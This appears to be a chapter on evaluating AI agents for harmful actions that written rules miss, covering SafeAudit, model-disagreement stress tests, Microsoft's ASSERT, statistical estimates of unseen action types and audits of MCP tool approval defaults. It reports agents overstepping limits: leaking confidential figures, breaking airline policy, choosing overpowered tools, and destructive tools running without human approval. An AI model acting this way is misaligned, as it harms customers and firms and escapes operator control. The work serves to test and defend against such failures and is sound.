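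## Testing for harmful actions that no rule prevents

A hazard analysis, whether written by a person or a language model, only predicts what an agent might do, while a test runs the agent and records what it does. But most tests start from the written rules, so they measure compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. A perfect score would show that a model follows the clauses, but not how it behaves in situations that no clause addresses. Finding missing rules requires test scenarios from another source, such as the agent's tools.

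### Unsafe cases that survive a benchmark's rules

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, present a framework called SafeAudit, which estimates how much a safety benchmark (a fixed collection of test cases) leaves out. It turns the benchmark into a short list of rules, gives them to an agent, and looks for new cases in which the agent still does harm:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists plausible sequences of tool calls, with a point where each could go wrong.
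2. It turns each sequence into test cases with a particular user, request and set of data. Some users give exact instructions, while others leave every choice to the agent.
3. For each case in the existing benchmark, a language model writes a rule that would prevent the failure, starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
4. A program picks a small set of these rules by greedy set cover. It takes the rule that makes the most benchmark cases safe, sets those cases aside, takes the rule that helps most with the rest, and so on. A person then removes duplicates.
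5. The agent attempts the new cases with one rule after another in its instructions. After each rule, a judge, which is also a language model, removes the cases that the agent now handles safely.

Suppose a benchmark has ten cases. Rule A fixes cases 1 to 6, rule B fixes 3 to 7, rule C fixes 8 to 10, and rule D fixes only 2 and 8. Greedy set cover takes A first because it fixes the most cases, then C because it fixes three of the remaining four, and then B for case 7. It leaves out D because A and C already fix those two cases.

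The result is the uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = generated cases still unsafe after every rule ÷ all generated cases

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an email agent to forward the quarterly financial figures to "the billing head". The agent finds two people with that title and picks the first, who is an outside contractor. Every tool call is valid, but the agent sends confidential figures outside the company.

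Chen and colleagues tested three benchmarks with four environments each. An environment is a simulated setting with its own tools, such as email or travel booking. The rule sets contained 7 to 20 rules. For each environment, they generated 500 cases with SafeAudit and 500 with each of two simpler methods. One was to ask a language model directly for ways the agent could fail, and the other was to start from a fixed list of risks. With three older models as agents, SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of 36 comparisons, with rates from 5.6 to 78.0 percent.

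They then tried five stronger models on five environments from one of the benchmarks. The figures are uncovered rates in percent:

| Environment | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 9.8 | 11.6 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 45.0 |
| Health | 13.4 | 17.6 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 39.8 |
| Travel | 8.0 | 26.8 | 25.6 | 21.2 | 46.4 |
| Social media | 7.6 | 22.8 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
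| Bank | 6.6 | 10.8 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 37.2 |

The judge is a small model with a reported accuracy of 91.5 percent. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-4.1 in four environments, SafeAudit still beat the simple method in all four, but its rate fell from 56.4 to 45.8 percent for email and rose from 37.8 to 43.6 percent for banking. The rankings therefore seem more reliable than the rates themselves. Three of GPT-5's five rates are below the judge's 8.5 percent error rate, so misjudged cases could account for a good part of them.

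In two environments, the researchers also calculated the rate for the first 10 generated cases, the first 20, and so on up to 100. It rose and then leveled off, which they interpret as gradually approaching broader coverage. But a percentage will level off in any large enough sample, so the plateau doesn't mean that SafeAudit is running out of new types of failure to find. If 40 of 100 cases stay unsafe, the rate is 40 percent whether they show one type of failure or 40. A count of distinct types would be more informative, and statistical estimators can extrapolate from such counts.

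### Missing rules and ignored rules

Chen and colleagues treat a case that stays unsafe as one the benchmark does not cover, but the agent may have ignored an adequate rule.

The differences between models suggest that this happens often. On email, Qwen3-32B's rate is more than four times GPT-5's, although the rules for both came from the same benchmark and a better model does not close gaps in the rules. The researchers list rule sets only for GPT-4o-mini, so the other models may have had slightly different ones, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

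The team's novelty analysis also suggests this. They sorted the remaining unsafe cases by how and at what stage the fault arose, and by what kind of information separated the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half the cases showed a pattern missing from the benchmark, but on one of the three benchmarks the share was only about 40 to 55 percent. The other cases matched patterns already in the benchmark, so the rules distilled from it should have helped.

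Three other features of the design affect the number:

- The denominator includes cases that the agent would have handled safely without any rules, and there was no control run to count them.
- The agent gets a new attempt with each rule, and one safe attempt removes the case, so luck can lower the rate.
- The prompt for generating cases tells the model to discard failures that a simple rule would easily block, which raises the rate.

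A specification can also seem to cover an agent's actions well because the agent is too incompetent to carry out the harmful ones. For example, an agent can't send anything to the wrong billing head if it can't find one. Llama 3.1 8B had lower rates of harmful actions than GPT-4o-mini in ten of the 12 environments, but without the rules it completed only 56 to 72 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 84 to 92 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

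Testers could separate these explanations by running each case under three conditions: with no rules, with the rules in the agent's instructions, and with software outside the model enforcing the rules.

| No rules | Rules in the instructions | Rules enforced outside | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | The case does not test the rules |
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | A rule covers the case and the agent follows it |
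| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | A rule covers the case and the agent ignores it |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A rule is missing or its scope is too narrow |

Suppose 200 of 500 cases stay unsafe when the rules are in the instructions, so the uncovered rate is 40 percent. If enforcement stops 150 of them, only 50 cases, or 10 percent of the total, are due to gaps in the rules. The firm then needs better enforcement for the 150 and new or wider rules for the 50. Chen and colleagues suggest outside enforcement as a topic for future work.

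Another experiment gives an idea of how large the compliance part can be. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates a written policy into a program that blocks forbidden tool calls. An agent with an airline's policy only in its instructions broke the policy in 66.3 percent of the calls that changed data. When the program also enforced the policy, the rate fell to 2.6 percent. For a shop's policy, it fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. Calls were scored only against written clauses, so missing rules did not affect these figures.

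Putting rules in an agent's instructions has less predictable effects. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), doing so cut violations in risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 percent. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models on 200 security incidents and found that the same policy text slightly reduced GPT-5.2's violations but greatly increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

Enforcement outside the agent also needs checking. Yu and colleagues found that a language model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating users. An agent under that rule would look safe only because it could do nothing. The firm should therefore include ordinary tasks in the three-way experiment and confirm that the agent can still finish them.

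The heating firm could adapt SafeAudit by replacing the benchmark's rules with its own four. If, with all four rules enforced, the assistant still told the inspectorate that an unsafe boiler had passed, the firm would have found a missing rule. However, language models both write and judge the cases, so the count omits any type of harm that neither model recognizes.

### Disagreement between models

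Another way to find gaps is to give several models the same request and see where they behave differently. If a specification settles what to do, models trained to follow it should mostly do the same thing. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea on a large scale.

They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflict, along with versions in which the user already leans toward one of them. One request asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. This produced over 410,000 requests, and the main analysis uses a more varied subset of 300,000.

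Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. An automated grader scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favoring it. The disagreement score uses whichever of the two values divides the models more:

disagreement = max(standard deviation of scores for value 1, standard deviation of scores for value 2)

For example, a customer asks the heating firm's assistant whether a rival's boiler is better, which sets honesty against loyalty to the firm. Four models score 6, 6, 0 and 0 for honesty, a standard deviation of 3, and 1, 1, 5 and 5 for loyalty, a standard deviation of 2. The disagreement is the larger of the two, 3. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

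The researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec to find out whether disagreement points to faults in a specification. Three language models voted on whether each answer complied. One of these judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested. The most interesting cases are those where the judges flagged all five answers. If the answers vary a lot and none is acceptable, the specification's requirements may be impossible to meet or unclear.

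| Sample of 1,000 requests | Judges flagged at least one answer | Judges flagged all five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is weak evidence, since varied answers are more likely to include a bad one even if the specification is clear. The last column is better evidence. When the researchers grouped requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, the judges flagged all five answers for 0.7 percent of low-disagreement requests and 9.7 percent of high-disagreement requests. But about 90 percent of the high-disagreement requests still had at least one acceptable answer, so disagreement gives reviewers a much better idea of where to look but doesn't prove that the specification has a fault there.

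Some of the flagged requests exposed contradictions in the specification. Models must assume good intentions and also avoid giving risky information, so for some research questions both answering and refusing break a rule. Other requests exposed choices the specification leaves open. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make firearms from household items, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges accepted every answer, so the specification apparently does not settle whether a model should offer further help.

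Pairs of judges also reached the same verdict on only 68 to 77 percent of answers, often because they interpreted the text differently. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions broke the requirement to be factual. A company could resolve this with one sentence on whether omissions can break that requirement.

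These requests are conversational, but a firm could compare models' actions in the same way. If one model offers the heating firm's customers a 5 percent discount and another asks the manager first, the firm probably needs a rule about discounts.

### Repairing the text and checking again

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) use disagreement between models to repair written definitions at the networking company Cisco. Models from different companies read the same definition, such as one for harassment, and decide whether a conversation fits it. When they disagree, a language model traces the disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts a change. A person reviews the change, and the models then label the same conversations again to test whether it worked.

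The resulting definition of harassment is over 300 lines long. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations when using a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.0 when using the long one. The long definition clearly settles more cases, but not necessarily correctly. Berlin and Swanda also warn that some disagreements have causes other than gaps in the definition, and that a sample of conversations may miss rare cases.

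Disagreement can have two causes, which *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) distinguishes for the rules computers use to communicate. The text may not cover a situation, or it may be loose enough to allow incompatible behaviors. Knowing the cause helps in deciding whether to add a rule or clarify an existing one.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) argues that agreement between models is weak evidence of correct behavior because models share training data and defaults. If every model entered sample text in a live police form, comparing their actions would not reveal the mistake.

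When a firm knows the right outcome of a task, repeated failure by several models can reveal a fault in the policy. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined customer-service tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and traced some of the failures to the policy. An airline's policy offered compensation for a delay only to passengers who also wanted to change or cancel their flight, while the benchmark's answer key expected compensation for other delayed passengers too. A shop's policy allowed exchanges only for a different version of the product, so a customer with a broken chair could not exchange it for an identical one. Both are scope errors, and a compliance test would have rewarded the models for repeating them. The paper treats the answer key as the true requirement, although some of these mismatches may be mistakes in the key.

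### A bank's check that missed loans

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, from August 2026, describes a gap that testing exposed in a demonstration agent for bank support. The agent needed verified authorization before reading or changing the data of anyone in a sensitive "risk tier", such as VIP customers. It had a working check for deposit accounts, which also covered new VIP accounts automatically. But the loan, brokerage and client-record services, which were added later, never called the check.

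Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, a tool that turns written requirements into tests. As *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains, a language model expands the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviors, which developers can edit. ASSERT then generates conversations across the conditions the developers choose. For the bank, the conversations varied the kind of record, the type of request and the pressure from the user. The traces showed whether authorization came before the agent read the data, which might not be clear from its final reply.

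The fix was a rule outside the model that looks at the risk tier in the record itself, whichever service the record comes from. Microsoft compared it with a stronger warning in the agent's instructions, using the same 72 prompts for each version:

| Version | Violations involving forbidden behavior | Violations involving permitted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% | 0% |
| Stronger warning | 6% | 0% |
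| Enforced rule | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the enforced rule did not achieve its result by blocking legitimate work. In a separate test with 120 cases, some users falsely claimed authority. A stronger warning and an automatic classifier each eliminated the forbidden behavior, but the agent mishandled 47 percent of legitimate requests with the warning and 27 percent with the classifier, the same share as the original agent.

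The new rule may also have a gap. In the published code, a record with no risk tier counts as "standard", so the rule lets the agent read it. If the bank added a mortgage service whose records lacked that field, the rule would not protect a VIP's mortgage records. Treating a missing tier as sensitive would be safer, although the agent would then refuse some harmless requests until someone filled in the field.

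The bank's written requirement already covered loans, so the scope error was in the software that enforced it. ASSERT could find the error because the requirement was general enough to apply to every product. Microsoft acknowledges that an underspecified behavior leads to an underspecified set of tests. If the heating firm rewrote its email rule as "no customer data may leave the firm", ASSERT could test whether the assistant also keeps the data out of web forms. ASSERT probably still wouldn't test for false statements to the building inspectorate.

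## Estimating how many action types remain unseen

Tests and hazard analyses find particular gaps, but they don't show how many action types everyone has overlooked. That number is the unknown part of the denominator in the coverage fraction. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many insect species live in a forest from a limited sample. They look at the rare species in the sample. If many species were caught only once, there are probably others that weren't caught at all.

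### Types seen once or twice

Suppose the heating firm takes 1,000 consequential actions from its assistant's traces and sorts them into 40 types. Ten of the types appear exactly once and five appear exactly twice. If n is the number of actions and f₁ is the number of types seen once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next action is of a new type is

f₁ ÷ n = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

Alan Turing developed this estimate while working on the Enigma code in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details. One way to justify it is to imagine shuffling the 1,000 actions and looking at the last one. Its type hasn't appeared earlier only if it is one of the ten types that occur once, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance. Action number 1,001 should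 have about the same chance of being a new type.

At 1 percent, the firm can expect to read about 100 more actions before it finds a new type. But a count of ten could easily have been six or 14 by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate to analyze how models make up facts, cites a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. With 95 percent confidence, the guarantee is only that the error is under about 16 percentage points for 1,000 observations and about half a point for a million. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate stayed close to the true value in simulations with two artificial distributions.

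Another formula, Chao1, estimates the number of types. If f₂ is the number of types seen twice,

total types ≥ types observed + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 40 + 100 ÷ 10 = 50

The firm has therefore probably missed at least ten types. Even if it wrote a rule for each of the 40 it has seen, those rules would cover at most about 80 percent of the types.

Chao1 gives a lower bound because the counts don't determine how rare each unseen type is. The 1 percent chance of seeing a new type could come from ten types that each make up one action in 1,000, or from thousands of much rarer ones. The formula is accurate if the types seen once and the unseen types are about equally common. If there are ten equally common unseen types, reading another 1,000 actions should reveal about six of them.

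### Results from software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these formulas to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on huge numbers of random inputs to find bugs. Each input makes the software follow some path through its code, and Böhme treats each path as a species. For a widely used image library, the results were:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
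| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The 12-hour figures imply about 6,400 paths in total. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, so the supposed lower bound of 6,400 was probably too high. One likely reason is that the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and makes variations of them, so its early inputs are not representative of its later ones.

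Böhme also ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs. The estimated total came within 10 percent of its final value in the first 12 hours for four programs, and took 48 hours for the other two. But the final value was itself an estimate made at 100 hours, so this mostly tests whether the estimates settle. For one of the two slower programs, the fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths by 100 hours and about 10,800 by 800 hours.

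Later results were less encouraging. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) compared seven estimators, counting blocks of code instead of paths. On five small programs whose true totals the researchers could determine, six of the seven eventually came within 15 percent on average. On larger programs, all seven produced "false peaks", totals that the fuzzer later exceeded. For the video software FFmpeg, the highest estimate after a day was 17,237 blocks, but after a week the fuzzer had already reached 22,555. For another program, all seven estimates indicated after three hours that the fuzzer had found every block, 1,095 in total, but by the end of the week it had found 1,124.

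When the researchers simulated sampling without any adaptation, they still got false peaks. The estimates were almost useless for predicting the true total until the number of inputs was within a factor of ten of the number needed to reach that total. In a separate analysis of 32 programs, they could identify a ceiling for only one after a week of fuzzing. Discovery often looks finished on an ordinary chart because each batch of new code takes several times longer to find than the last. So a count of distinct types that has leveled off can be misleading, even though it would be better evidence than SafeAudit's plateau. The heating firm can reasonably keep looking if the estimate is ten missing types, but an estimate of zero is a poor reason to stop.

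### Several new types in one task

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that observations are independent. An agent's actions usually aren't, because one unusual task can produce several unusual actions. If a customer dies, the agent might close an account, write to the family's lawyer and cancel a service contract, all for the first time.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a single run badly distorts the estimate. After 99 runs of a program, four pieces of code have been seen only once. The 100th run enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number of pieces seen only once jumps to 1,021. Dividing that by the number of runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece of code. There are three, so the estimate is 3 percent.

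The firm can make the same estimate for tasks. Suppose its 1,000 actions came from 100 tasks, and the ten types seen once all occurred in four of those tasks. The chance that the next task contains a new action type is then about 4 ÷ 100, or 4 percent, whereas dividing the ten types by 100 tasks would give 10 percent.

With this correction, the median error on eight real programs was about a fifth of the usual estimate's. That test used a non-adaptive fuzzer. With an adaptive fuzzer, the corrected method overestimated the chance of finding new code, and one older method underestimated it at least a hundredfold for every program. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that an adaptive fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs. People who test agents also adapt, since they usually follow up anything odd they notice. The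 firm should therefore calculate its estimates from ordinary traces and leave out those from testers who were looking for problems.

New code is also much more common than new bugs. In four programs with known bugs, even the corrected estimate was off by 38 to 348 times the true chance of a new bug. Many new action types will likewise be harmless, so the chance of a new type is best treated as an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of harm.

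### Two lists of hazards

A different estimate works with people's lists instead of traces. Suppose the heating firm's manager and an engineer each list the hazards they can think of without talking to each other. The manager lists 30, the engineer lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 hazards. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total, which biologists use to count animals by catching, marking and recapturing them, is

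n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The engineer found 18 of the manager's 30 hazards, or 60 percent. If the engineer also found 60 percent of all the hazards there are, then the engineer's 24 are 60 percent of 40. About four hazards are still missing.

This works only if a hazard that one person finds is no more likely than any other to be on the other person's list. In practice, some hazards are much easier to spot than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each reviewer finds 90 percent of the 50 obvious ones and 10 percent of the 50 obscure ones. Each list then has 50 hazards, with about 41 in common, and the formula gives a total of 61. The reviewers have found 59 between them and think they are nearly done, but they have missed 41. Shared blind spots have the same effect, so the estimated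 total for the London blood-thinner clinic was probably too low as well.

In the 1990s, software engineers tested estimates of this kind on inspections, in which several people separately read a document and look for defects. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues used inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents with known defects. They formed every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best method was typically off by more than 27 percent. With four or more, the methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error of 5 to 16 percent.

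The researchers recommended one of these methods, the jackknife. In its simplest version, as Liyanage and colleagues give it, the estimate for k reviewers is

total = hazards found + (k − 1) ÷ k × hazards that only one reviewer found

If four people at the heating firm found 36 hazards between them, and eight of these were on only one person's list, the estimated total would be 36 + ¾ × 8 = 42.

Estimates with a good median can still include some very bad ones. A follow-up paper, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998), found that one method for pairs of inspectors sometimes gave about four times the true number. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gave no answer for 29 percent of pairs. It divides by the number of items that appear on both lists, so it fails when the lists have nothing in common. Two reviewers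 are still much better than one, but the firm should treat the estimate of 40 as a rough minimum and find at least two more people before relying on it. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* noted that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that experience of applying these methods in practice was lacking.

### The rule of three

Often a firm has a particular kind of harm in mind and has never seen it happen. If an event has probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

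(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the assistant has made 1,000 tool calls without disclosing customer data, the firm can be 95 percent confident that it discloses such data in fewer than 3 calls in 1,000. This bound follows from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of calls observed. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

That may be good enough for a small office, but not for an agent that makes a million calls a day:

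| Calls tested without the event | Upper limit per call | Upper limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 0.003, or about one a year |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But an agent that passes 1,000 tests could still take the harmful action thousands of times on its first day. The operator would need three days' worth of calls without that action to put the limit at one a day.

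The rule also assumes that somebody would notice the event. A count made in August of Anthropic's incidents, for example, would have missed the false police tip. If reviewers recognize only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. The trials also have to be independent. If 1,000 calls came from 20 tasks, the number of trials may be closer to 20, which gives a limit of about 14 percent of tasks.

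The choice of trials also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team (people who try to make a system misbehave) finds none. A team's findings depend on its members, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools it gives the model.

The firm can also use the rule of three to check its list of action types. It could write the list from January's traces and then read 1,000 actions from February. If every action fits a type on the list, the firm can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of actions like February's are of a new type. When no type appears exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, so the rule of three is safer. Lee and Böhme avoid an estimate of zero by replacing a count of zero with one.

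### Applying the estimates to agents

Researchers have recently begun to use these estimates on AI systems, though mostly to count things other than an agent's action types. *NOVA* (2026) uses Good-Turing to estimate the chance that an AI generator's next output differs from everything in its current batch. The estimate applies only to the generator in its current state. Similarly, giving an agent a new model, instruction or tool can introduce new action types. If the heating firm connects the agent to a bank's server, the 1,000 old actions provide no information about payments. The firm should start a new count after such a change and keep the old list of types.

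Test traces have a similar limitation. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the firm tests its assistant on quotations and repair bookings, a low estimate means only that few action types remain unseen in those two tasks. A journalist's question about an accident could still lead the assistant to take a new type of action.

Like the coverage fraction, these estimates depend on how people divide actions into types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to units extracted from models, points out that failing to merge paraphrases inflates the number of units seen once. The next action is certain to be new if every action is its own type, and can never be new if all actions are one type. For a less extreme case, suppose the heating firm's manager decides that four of the ten types seen once are really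 two types, each seen twice. The firm now has 38 types, six seen once and seven seen twice, and Chao1 gives 38 + 36 ÷ 14, or about 41, instead of 50. The estimate of missing types has dropped from ten to three, although no one has read any more traces. The manager should therefore decide how to divide the types before counting them, and ideally have a second person sort the same actions.

A type that has appeared once is barely better understood than one that has never appeared. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to situations with fewer examples than a minimum the user chooses. If the heating firm wanted at least three examples of a type before trusting its rule, it would add the types seen once or twice to the unseen ones. The sample has 10 types seen once and 5 seen twice, which account for 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 actions, or another 2 percent.

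The formulas also don't account for severity, and neither does the coverage fraction. A type that makes up one action in a million has almost no effect on the chance that the next action is new, but an agent that takes a million actions a day would take one of that type about once a day. The firm should therefore read the rare cases, starting with those that could injure someone, and use hazard analysis to look for dangerous types that its traces are too short to contain.

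## What audits of tool permissions have found

A firm can audit an agent's permissions before the agent has done anything, so the audit can find possible actions that don't appear in any trace. Audits of thousands of MCP servers show how often searches for destructive tools miss them, and how often such tools can run by default without approval.

### Permissions granted, used and needed

An audit compares the permissions an agent has, the ones it uses, the ones its tasks require, and what the code of its tools can do. For update_record, the heating firm might find these differences:

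| What the auditor looks at | Where to find it | Result for update_record |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions granted | Settings of the database login | It can change customer records, invoices and staff pay |
| Permissions used | Six months of logs | The assistant changed only customer records |
| Permissions needed | The assistant's tasks | Customer records, and invoices if an engineer reports an overcharge |
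| What the code can do | The tool's source code, or a trial run | It also saves a copy of every old entry on the server |

The assistant doesn't need access to staff pay, so the firm can withdraw that access and then won't need a rule about changing wages. The inventory should include the saved copies as an effect. Invoices are harder to handle, because trimming the permissions to match the logs would remove access that the assistant needs on rare occasions.

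Unused permissions are common outside AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excess privileges in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. These excess permissions persist because the people and programs that have them mostly never use them. An agent that inherits such an account may be less restrained. In another cited study, which tested 11 agents with 544 scenarios, six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases.

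The permissions an agent needs are the hardest to determine. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a direct test for coding agents, in which the auditor removes a permission and checks whether the agent can still complete the task. *SkillScope* (2026) judges need by the user's request, since the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. The results of both methods depend on which tasks the auditor tries. If the heating firm tested only quotations and repair bookings, it would conclude that its assistant never needs to report a gas leak.

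Withdrawing unneeded permissions does not prevent harmful uses of the permissions an agent needs. The assistant has to submit web forms to do its job, and it could use the same permission to submit a false safety certificate.

### The Android studies of 2011

Much of this work follows studies of phone apps. In 2011, an Android app had to list the permissions it requested before the user installed it. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, built a program that compared this list with the largest set of permissions the app's code could need.

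The researchers first had to find out which Android functions require which permissions, because the official documentation covered only 78 of them. They changed Android to record every permission check and ran automated tests on it. They found 1,259 functions that require a permission and six errors in the documentation.

In one audit of 940 apps, about a third asked for more permissions than they could use. Over half of these asked for only one extra permission, and the usual cause seems to have been developers' confusion. For example, some developers requested camera access although their app only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it.

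To check the results, Felt and colleagues reviewed 40 apps by hand. The program had reported 42 unnecessary permissions in them, and three of these reports were wrong. Two of the errors happened because an app ran a typed system command that was not in the researchers' list of functions. The run_command tool causes the same problem in an agent's inventory.

The comparison is harder for agents. An app's code determines which functions it can call, so an auditor can work out an upper limit on what it calls. A language model selects tools as it runs, depending on what people ask and what it reads.

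### Who asks before a destructive action

The MCP standard states that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not specify which program must request approval. The host can request it before forwarding a call to a server. The server can also request it by sending a question that the host relays to the user, but only if the host supports this.

Developers of MCP servers and hosts sometimes rely on each other to require confirmation for destructive tool calls. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server for mapping software that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", although many hosts don't gate them.

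The researchers measured both sides by reading source code. They called a tool destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They took the 200 most popular of the 17,554 eligible code repositories in the official MCP registry, plus 800 others at random. A rule-based program extracted 16,711 tools from these repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers excluded 100 flagged tools that they had used to develop the program and selected 366 of the rest for closer study.

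Two language models from different companies, both with access to the code, separately labeled all 366 tools. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89 percent of the tools and on its type of confirmation for 95 percent. A third model settled the disagreements, and 269 tools ended up labeled destructive. Two people then labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. Their labels matched the models' on the type of confirmation for 58 tools, and on destructiveness for 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. The models had labeled the other five destructive, but the people considered their effects harmless or reversible, such as renaming a project.

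The team weighted the results to represent the whole registry, and added a sample of tools that the program had failed to flag:

| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Marks the tool as destructive but asks nobody | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation, but accepts one from the model | 8.9% |
| Asks a person if the host can relay the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
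| Refuses unless a person has agreed | 0.5% |

An estimated 90 percent of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 82 to 95 percent. The split between the first two rows is much less certain.

Yao and colleagues also studied 41 popular open-source hosts. Twenty-five were applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 were kits that programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does when a newly installed copy receives an ordinary tool call. A second agent from another company traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

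Thirty-two of the 41 hosts, 16 applications and all 16 kits, had no approval step by default. Seven asked the user before ordinary calls. One, OpenAI's Codex command-line program, used the marks on the tool to decide whether a call needed approval, and another used a language model. In the other 39, marking a tool as destructive did not change what the host did, so the marks in the table's second row usually provide no protection.

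The researchers then paired each of the 269 tools with each host. In 60.7 percent of the pairs with the 25 hosts that are applications, the tool would run without enforced approval. Across all 41 hosts, the figure was 74.9 percent. Servers requested human approval in only about 3 percent of the pairs with applications, so whether a tool needs approval depends almost entirely on the host's default.

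The figure of 60.7 percent depends heavily on which applications the researchers chose. It fell to 47.5 percent when they added seven closed-source applications, which they assessed from documentation instead of code. They also weighted every application equally, regardless of how many users it has, and did not account for settings that users have changed.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found similar results in a broader sample, using language models to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub. Of these, 37.2 percent had an approval step that pauses a tool call, and 77.2 percent had a list for switching tools or servers on and off. A fifth had neither. An approval step can exist in the code but be off by default, so the share of applications that ask by default is probably somewhat lower. In the smaller study, that share was eight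 of 25, or 32 percent, leaving out the host where a model decides.

If a firm has no rule about a tool, the host's default is in effect the firm's rule. Depending on which application the heating firm installs, the assistant could ask before every email or send them all without asking, even though nobody at the firm chose either behavior.

### Destructive tools that the search missed

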